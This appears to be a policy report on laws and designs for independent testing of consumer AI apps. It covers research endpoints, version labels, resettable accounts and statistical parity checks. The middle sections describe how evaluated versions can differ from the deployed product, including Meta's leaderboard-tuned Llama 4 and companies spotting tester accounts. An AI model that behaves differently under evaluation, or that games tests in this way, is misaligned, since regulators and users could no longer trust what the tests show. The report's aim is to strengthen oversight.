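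An FTC settlement can lead to outside scrutiny of a company. Facebook's 2019 privacy settlement required an independent assessor to examine the company's privacy programme every two years. A similar order against an AI company could require regular tests of its app, but only after the FTC had alleged a violation, and the tests would cover only that company.

### Ofcom and the gap around chatbots

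Britain's Online Safety Act gives Ofcom, the communications regulator, unusually direct testing powers. Ofcom can require a company to test or demonstrate its service, and can watch remotely as the results come in. It can also appoint a specialist to report on the company, at the company's expense.

However, the Act was written for social networks, search engines and pornography sites. Ofcom explained in 2024 that the Act applies to a chatbot that searches several websites or lets users share its output with one another. A chatbot that only talks to one person at a time can fall outside it.

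This gap limited what Ofcom could investigate about Grok. In January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexualised images that Grok had posted there. It later said it could not investigate the creation of such images in the separate Grok app, because of the way the Act treats chatbots. In February, the government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots.

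British researchers have no equivalent of Article 40 in force. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to make regulations requiring online services to give researchers information. Until such regulations apply, researchers depend on the company's consent. Even once they apply, they would cover access to information, not permission to run tests.

In the UK, Ofcom has legal powers over some apps, but it has far less experience of testing AI than the AI Security Institute, which works through voluntary agreements.

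### China and medical devices

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before they release a generative AI service to the public, if the service could influence public opinion. Because the requirement applies to the public service, a company that uses a model only internally does not have to file. Article 92 of the EU AI Act applies to the model instead.

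A 2024 technical standard describes the tests. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions. Officials may also put their own questions to the service. By the end of 2025, regulators had approved more than 600 services.

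This shows that a government can examine hundreds of consumer AI products before release. But it is a poor model of independent evaluation, because the company does much of the testing, the results are not public, and outside researchers have no role. Many of the test questions check for political content that the government forbids. Testing before release also cannot catch later changes to the system prompt, such as the one that made Grok produce antisemitic output overnight.

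Medical-device law handles later changes better. In the EU, manufacturers must collect evidence about a device for as long as people use it, and must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner if someone dies. For riskier devices, private inspection bodies approve the product before it goes on sale, then make unannounced visits and test samples. The US Food and Drug Administration can order makers of certain devices to study them after they go on sale.

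A health chatbot under such rules would need a system for noticing missed emergencies, and the company could not replace the model without considering whether the change needed a new approval. But the rules apply only to products that their makers intend for a medical purpose. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is meant to support medical care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Regulators can disregard such a statement if the product's design or advertising contradicts it, but it gives the company a strong first argument that the rules don't apply.

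Most of the evidence under device law also comes from the manufacturer. Device law's advantage over the AI laws is that the manufacturer's duty continues after launch and concerns the product patients actually use.

### The four answers

| Law or power | App or model? | Who gets access? | From when? | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Model | AI Office and its appointed experts | 2 August 2026 | Information requests sent; no known compulsory evaluation |
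| EU AI Act, Articles 75 and 75a | App, if the same company made the model | AI Office and its appointed experts | 2 August 2026 | No known order to open a consumer app |
| EU Code of Practice | Mainly the model | Qualified evaluators, usually chosen by the company | Signed in 2025 | Signatories use outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | App, if designated or part of a designated service | Researchers, who get data but no right to test | January 2027 for ChatGPT | Yes, for AI Overviews; X fined over public data |
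| California SB 53 | Model | The public, through published documents | January 2026 | Companies publish plans; a watchdog has alleged a breach |
| New York RAISE Act | Model | The public and the state, through documents and reports | January 2027 | Not yet in force |
| California SB 243 | Companion app | The public and the state, through published procedures and reports | January 2026; annual reports from July 2027 | First reports not yet due |
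| FTC orders and subpoenas | Either | FTC | Already available | Yes, in 2025 and 2026 |
| UK Online Safety Act | App, but not every chatbot | Ofcom and specialists it appoints; researchers only after new regulations | Ofcom's powers already apply | Investigation of X over Grok's images |
| China's filing rules | Public AI service | Regulators | August 2023 | Yes, for more than 600 services |
| Medical-device law | Product with a medical purpose | Regulators and, in the EU, inspection bodies | Before and after sale | Routinely for devices; ChatGPT Health is not sold as one |

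## What would a duty to give evaluators access look like?

No law in force gives independent researchers the right to test an app. Such a law could require something small, such as a version label on every reply, or something large, such as outside access before a product may launch, and each requirement would remove a different obstacle.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest plan for outside scrutiny. Under it, independent auditors would examine whole AI companies, including unreleased models and internal decisions, so app testing is a small part of the plan. Gorijavolu and colleagues ask for less, but all their requests concern the products that patients use.

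| Option | Obstacle it would remove | Named backer | What testers would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version identifiers and change logs | Nobody can tell whether the product changed during or after a test | Gorijavolu and colleagues | Speed and volume |
| Disclosure of user signals | Testers don't know which account details to vary | Gorijavolu and colleagues | A way to vary them cleanly |
| Resettable test accounts | Testers can't return to a known starting point | None found | Speed and volume |
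| Research endpoint | App tests are slow, and API tests measure something else | Kirgis and colleagues; Gorijavolu and colleagues | Proof that the endpoint matches the app |
| Regulator-run testing | Companies can refuse access | The EU, which already has the power | Published results |
| Access as a condition of launch | Outsiders start weeks or months late | None found for apps; US Senate negotiators want a power to block unsafe models | Time to finish before the next version |
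| Access above a user threshold | Companies that don't volunteer stay closed | None found for test access | Access to small but risky products |

### Labels, change logs and user signals

A version identifier for an app would have to cover the product as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues describe "configuration drift", in which a company keeps the same model but changes the system prompt, a filter, the routing rules or a tool, making earlier test results misleading. The identifier could be a short code that the company's software calculates from all these settings, which would show that something had changed without revealing what.

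Software should generate the label, because staff who write labels by hand may not know about every change. If the label had covered the code around the Grok bot, it would have changed as soon as the faulty update of July 2025 went live. Testers would have known to run their tests then, though the label would not have shown that the bot was praising Hitler.

A change log would add a short explanation, which Gorijavolu and colleagues want for every change to the model, its safeguards or its personalisation that affects health advice. They point out that a clinical trial has to specify the dose of a drug or the version of a device, while a study of a chatbot often can't. Companies could object that attackers would use the log to find weakened safeguards. But a company could record that a self-harm filter changed on 3 March without giving the new threshold.

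Publishing labels and logs is probably the cheapest option, even for a small firm, because a company that can undo a faulty update must already keep some record of what it is running. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a US Senate measure that would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. A duty to publish labels and logs could fit into a law of that kind.

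Disclosing which user signals a system can use would also reduce the number of combinations testers have to try. Suppose a researcher suspects that any of twelve signals, such as location, payment plan or stored memory, might affect the answer to a health question. Even if each signal had only two settings, there would be 4,096 combinations to test. If the company disclosed that only three of the signals could reach the model or the router, there would be only eight.

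Companies under such a duty might list all the data they collect, to be safe. Gorijavolu and colleagues found that privacy policies already name categories of data but rarely explain whether those data affect the answers. A useful duty would therefore cover only data that can change an answer.

### Accounts that testers can reset

Resettable test accounts would let a tester set an account's age, country, plan and stored memories, save that state, and restore it before each new question. Several research teams have run into the problem these accounts would solve, but no organisation appears to have proposed them as a separate duty.

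Such access would let evaluators compare the same account with memory on and off. It would also let adults test the protections for teenagers without breaking the company's rules.

Privacy is a minor concern because the account holders are invented. Misuse is a more serious one, since being able to start over without limit would also help someone trying to get around a safeguard. The company could give these accounts only to approved testers and keep all its normal safeguards running on them. But it would then know which accounts belonged to testers and could treat those accounts differently.

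### What a research endpoint would have to provide

A research endpoint would let a program send questions to the finished product. OpenAI's chat endpoints offered roughly the app's model without most of the product around it. Kirgis and colleagues asked for an API that behaves like the app, and Gorijavolu and colleagues want large-scale access to "browser-equivalent workflows". Brundage and colleagues set API access with "permissive rate limits" as the minimum for auditors.

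A law would need to be more exact than that. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without specifying what this means. Nobody appears to have published a complete specification for consumer apps. The terms below are one way to write it, and the figures are illustrative.

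| Term | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Product layers | The same system prompt, router, search, tools and filters as the app, with banners and warnings included in the reply |
| Memory | Testers can load, inspect, switch off and erase it |
| Version | An identifier on every reply, and the option to keep one version for 30 days |
| Volume | At least 10,000 queries a day for each approved team |
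| Price | No more than the company's ordinary API price, with free access for unfunded research |
| Eligibility | An outside body approves teams under published rules |
| Publication | No company approval; 30 days' notice for security flaws |
| Test questions | The company may not train on them or share them |

At 10,000 queries a day, five runs of the Stanford team's full question set would take about two weeks instead of 119 days. The roughly 51,000 app answers in the Stanford study would cost about $1,500 at the rates Meta charges for Muse Wonder, assuming each query used 5,000 tokens of input, mostly hidden instructions, and 500 of output. Models that reason at length would cost more, but still far less than the staff time needed for testing by hand.

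The requirement to keep a version available for 30 days is the term most likely to cause trouble. The company would have to run an old configuration alongside the new one, even if the old one contained a fault the company had just fixed. An exception for dangerous faults seems reasonable if the company records each use of it in the change log.

Eligibility for access should not depend on the company's goodwill. California may offer a starting point. In September 2026 it adopted laws that set standards for outside audits of AI, which the governor's office considers the first in the country, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But rules written for professional auditors could exclude university teams and journalists, who have done most of the app testing so far.

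Social media shows why the right to publish needs to be explicit. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that some platforms have required researchers to submit drafts before publication. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) describes a computing environment, offered to some researchers, in which TikTok can monitor all their work. TikTok employees also check larger queries by hand before releasing the results. A chatbot company with the same arrangement could see which weakness a team was investigating and fix it before the team had finished. Users would benefit from the fix, but the published result would make the product look safer than it had been.

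Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside testing has to protect both the developer's information and the evaluator's, including test questions that lose their value once a developer has seen them. Technical protection for both sides is still at an early stage, so for now evaluators would have to rely on a contract. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, has tried such protection with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in public use.

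### Copying, misuse and cost

A research endpoint would make copying easier than a chat window does, but the daily limit would restrict how much each team could copy. At 10,000 queries a day, a single team would need more than four years to match the 16 million exchanges in the copying that Anthropic alleged. Eligibility rules could also exclude anyone who trains competing models.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, warned in *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties* that outside access can endanger trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse. It added that an API between researcher and company reduces both risks. The design here fits that approach, because testers would receive answers, not the model or its hidden instructions, and the product's filters would stay on.

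Wang and colleagues argue that researchers cannot find the cause of a gap between app and API unless they can intervene in individual layers, which is a good reason to let a few testers switch those filters off.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, and even the lowest lets auditors turn safety filters on and off. But an endpoint without filters would be valuable to someone seeking help with a weapon, so only auditors under contract should have access to it. Most studies of flattery, news sources or health advice don't need it.

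NTIA also warns about the privacy of people whose data an evaluation might reveal. An endpoint that worked only with invented accounts would largely avoid this risk. A harder problem is that evaluators want the company not to keep their questions, while the company needs to detect abuse. Automatic checks, with human review only when a check flags possible abuse, would be a workable compromise.

The cost would fall more heavily on small firms. A company's app must already exchange messages with its servers, so much of the connection exists, but adding loadable memory, pinned versions and support for testers could occupy several engineers. OpenAI could easily spare them, but a ten-person company with a companion app might not be able to. This is an argument for exempting small firms, or for asking them only for labels and permission to test through the browser.

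### Could a company serve testers something different?

The main technical objection is that a company would control both the research endpoint and the app, so it could give testers a more careful version or neglect the endpoint until it no longer resembled the product. Evidence from social media and AI leaderboards suggests this concern is realistic.

Bekavac and Mayer tested the research APIs that TikTok and Meta provide under the EU's Digital Services Act. They created accounts for invented users interested in politics and recorded every post that Instagram recommended to them before the 2024 US election and that TikTok recommended to them around the 2025 German election. They collected over 4,000 posts in more than 200 hours, then looked for the same posts through the research APIs.

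| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended posts that researchers could retrieve | About 75% | About 50% |
| Data fields sent to a user's browser that researchers also received | 17% | 42% |
| Limit on requests | 1,000 a day | 1,000 a week |

The Instagram result mostly reflects a rule that limited full access to accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered the minimum to 100, which would exclude only about 2.5% of the same posts. Deletion probably caused much of TikTok's loss, since 18% to 23% of the posts had gone offline within weeks. The Instagram figure for data fields comes from a single post, and the TikTok figure comes from a 2023 comparison by other researchers.

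The missing material was not random, though. At the last check, 54% of the political posts on TikTok were still online, compared with 79% of the others. The fields missing from the research APIs also appeared to include warnings, fact-check labels and signs that a platform had reduced a post's reach, so a researcher who relied on those APIs would have missed much of what the platforms did about harmful posts.

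A chatbot endpoint could fail in the same way by leaving out a crisis banner or the name of the model that answered. A limit like Meta's would be even more damaging, because one request to a chatbot produces only one answer. A thousand requests a week is less than an eighth of what the Stanford team's browser tool could send.

The Llama 4 case is closer to the fear that testers will get a special version. LMArena is a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 Maverick, quoted by Willison, reported an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". Anyone who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

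Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, but heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* found no notice that the score did not apply to the free model. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The special version wrote longer replies with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena complained that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions.

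LMArena added the ordinary Maverick, which came 32nd, according to a social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) later showed that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard shortly before the release, or 43 counting its tests of image understanding. A company that tests 27 versions and reports only the best score will tend to get a flattering result even if the versions are equally good.

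Both cases show that the version available for testing can differ greatly from the one people use, though neither shows a company secretly deceiving safety evaluators. The platforms documented many of their limits, and Meta was competing for a place on a leaderboard. People discovered the Llama 4 problem because Meta had released the ordinary model for anyone to run. Nobody outside OpenAI can run ChatGPT on their own computer, so testers would need another way to compare versions.

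### Checking the endpoint against the app

Testers could send the same questions to the research endpoint and to ordinary app accounts at the same time, then grade both sets of answers without knowing which was which. Testing through the app is slower, so they would use it only to verify the endpoint's results.

Suppose the endpoint answers 96% of questions correctly and the app 92.6%, a difference equal to the average gap in the Stanford study. The testers want an 80% chance of detecting this gap if it exists, and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The standard formula gives the number of questions for each side:

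(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.96 × 0.04 + 0.926 × 0.074) ÷ 0.034² ≈ 725

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The terms in the middle measure how much the results vary by chance, and 0.034 is the gap. At the Stanford team's pace of 50 questions an hour, the app side would take about 15 hours. An evaluator with an account could run it overnight.

The formula treats the two sets of questions as unrelated. Using the same questions on both sides removes some of the noise. If the results differed on 7% of the questions, for example, about 470 questions would be enough.

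The work depends heavily on the size of the gap.

| Difference between endpoint and app | Questions per side | Time at 50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis banner appears in 90% of replies, against 70% | About 60 | Just over an hour |
| 96% correct, against 92.6% | About 725 | 15 hours |
| 96% correct, against 95% | About 6,700 | Five and a half days |
| Dangerous advice in 1 reply in 1,000, against 2 | About 23,500 | Almost 20 days |

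A parity check between the evaluators' endpoint and the app could quickly expose an endpoint that was much safer than the app, but it would be poor at finding small differences in rare failures. Passing the check on school science questions would also be little evidence that the two versions treat a suicidal user the same way. The questions should therefore come from the subject under study, and testers should keep them secret.

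One failed check would not prove cheating, since an honest company checked monthly would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A failure should therefore lead to a second, larger check, and then to questions for the company. The failure could have an innocent explanation, such as an A/B test that reached the app accounts but not the endpoint.

The check also fails if the company can recognise the app accounts that testers use. Bekavac and Mayer propose letting researchers collect public data independently, partly to verify what a platform gives them. This is the right principle, and a law would need to protect such collection from bans in companies' terms. But they also suggest letting platforms require approved internet addresses or specially registered accounts. Either requirement would defeat a parity check, because the company would know which users to treat well.

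Testers would do better to use many people's ordinary paid accounts. Volunteers could each paste in a few questions, as 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users did for Wang, Ho and Koyejo. With 100 volunteers, each would paste in seven or eight of the 725 questions.

Brundage and colleagues propose another safeguard, in which auditors build a statistical signature of a model's answers and check whether the deployed product matches it. They include this in their second level of audit, which they expected to become practical in early to mid-2026. Auditors may find it easier to detect a substituted model this way than to detect an altered filter. Brundage and colleagues put proof based on secure hardware and cryptography in their highest level, which they thought might be ready in late 2027 at the earliest.

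Version identifiers would help here too. If the endpoint and the app showed the same label while running different configurations, the company would have made a false statement that a regulator could punish and an employee could report. That risk would deter companies more than a three-point gap on a test, which they can explain away.

### Live speech and agents

An endpoint that takes in and returns only text can't represent a spoken conversation. Testers would need one that carried sound in both directions, let the caller interrupt, and recorded the exact timing. OpenAI already sells much of this in its API for GPT-Live-1. To match ChatGPT Voice, OpenAI would have to add the app's instructions, background model and safeguards. A parity check with 725 ten-minute calls would involve about 121 hours of speech, but would take about six hours with 20 calls running at once.

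To test an agent, evaluators need more than a connection to it. After a workshop, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) concluded in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* that many existing test methods suit agents badly, because agents act over long periods and pursue open-ended goals. For a product like dots, a company would have to supply a test environment with an invented mailbox and calendar, a test payment card, imitation shops, and a log of the actions each safeguard stopped.

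The environment could also include an artificial clock. In the television refund example, the price could then fall after three simulated weeks, which would take only a few real minutes. No organisation appears to have proposed a legal duty to provide such an environment for consumer agents, and building one would cost much more than building an endpoint.

Even a good test environment would share the weaknesses of mock websites and automated test accounts, so a duty to give evaluators access to agents would have to include some supervised testing in ordinary accounts.

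### Regulators or private auditors?

An endpoint for researchers leads to testing only if researchers choose to use it. Having a regulator run the tests would ensure that they happen, and the regulator could demand access that companies would not give a university. The EU's AI Office already has this power over many apps. In the US, the main proposals rely on private auditors and focus on models rather than apps.

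The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would have the government license "independent verification organizations". Trahan's office explains in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) that each very large developer would have to retain one to assess whether its controls reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. Large developers would also need an auditor to certify that they follow their own published plans, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill.

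OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including its requirement for independent audits, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July.

*The FRONTIER Act* would do little for app testing. Its auditors would look for catastrophic risks, and the text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office excludes some harm involving a model and other software if the model did not contribute materially. A missing crisis banner is harmful, but it is neither catastrophic nor a fault of the model. The bill's most useful idea for apps may be its treatment of small firms, since Obernolte's office says it sets "tiered requirements based on the size" of the developer.

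California may go further with the ASSURE Act, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December with two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, as co-sponsors (Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). The bill would put outside safety auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). These auditors would be well placed to check that a research endpoint matched the app, if the law gave them that task.

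Brundage and colleagues offer a better basis for auditing consumer products because they want auditors to cover risks such as emotional dependence on AI and encouragement of self-harm. According to their comparison, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act omit this category. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one $1 million or more, and continuous auditing several million dollars a year. These sums would ruin many start-ups, though they are small for OpenAI.

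They also want audit findings to expire automatically when an important assumption behind them stops being true. This would suit apps, which change constantly, but nobody has agreed on how large a change should cancel a finding. If every new system prompt cancelled the findings, a chatbot might never have a valid audit.

### At launch, or after a product becomes popular?

A duty must also specify when evaluators get access. The strictest version would forbid a launch until outsiders had tested the product. No organisation appears to have proposed this for consumer apps. The closest is a draft from Senate negotiators that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including any access duty that California adopted.

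Companies would object that this slows releases, and they would be right about thorough testing. Collecting answers for the Stanford study took about eleven weeks, as long as OpenAI took to release GPT-5.6 after GPT-5.5. A research endpoint would shorten the work, but delaying every update by even a few weeks would hold back improvements, including safety fixes.

A milder condition, requiring only that approved testers get access on launch day, would avoid most of this. The company could still launch whenever it liked. For GPT-Live, testers would have had access 64 days before the public API opened, without delaying the product. Spammers would gain nothing, because only approved testers could use the endpoint.

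A user threshold would spare small firms. The EU already places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, but no organisation appears to have proposed a threshold for access to test AI apps. Some American bills do attach duties to the product. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) would require a "large chatbot provider" to publish and follow a child protection plan, though the bill's last recorded step was in February. In Maryland, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit, urged legislators to add testing requirements for chatbot providers to a bill. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, which compares such bills across the US, has separate columns for independent audits and testing requirements.

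The definition of a covered product would matter as much as the user threshold. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to shape state chatbot laws so that some of their key products are exempt. A law that covered only "companion chatbots" would invite arguments about whether a general assistant is covered. Counting everyone who uses a company's AI products would leave less room for such arguments.

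It would be better to apply the threshold once, to the company, than to each feature separately. Once a company met the threshold, it would have to give evaluators access to each new feature from the day the feature opened to the general public. If each feature had its own threshold, GPT-Live or dots could reach millions of people before the duty began. Small trials by invitation could stay exempt.

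Even a well-chosen user threshold would miss some products that deserve testing. Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users in November, far below the EU's figure, but an agent like this can do more damage in one person's accounts than a chatbot can. Agents that spend money or send messages, and companions aimed at teenagers, probably need a much lower threshold, with simpler duties for the smallest firms.
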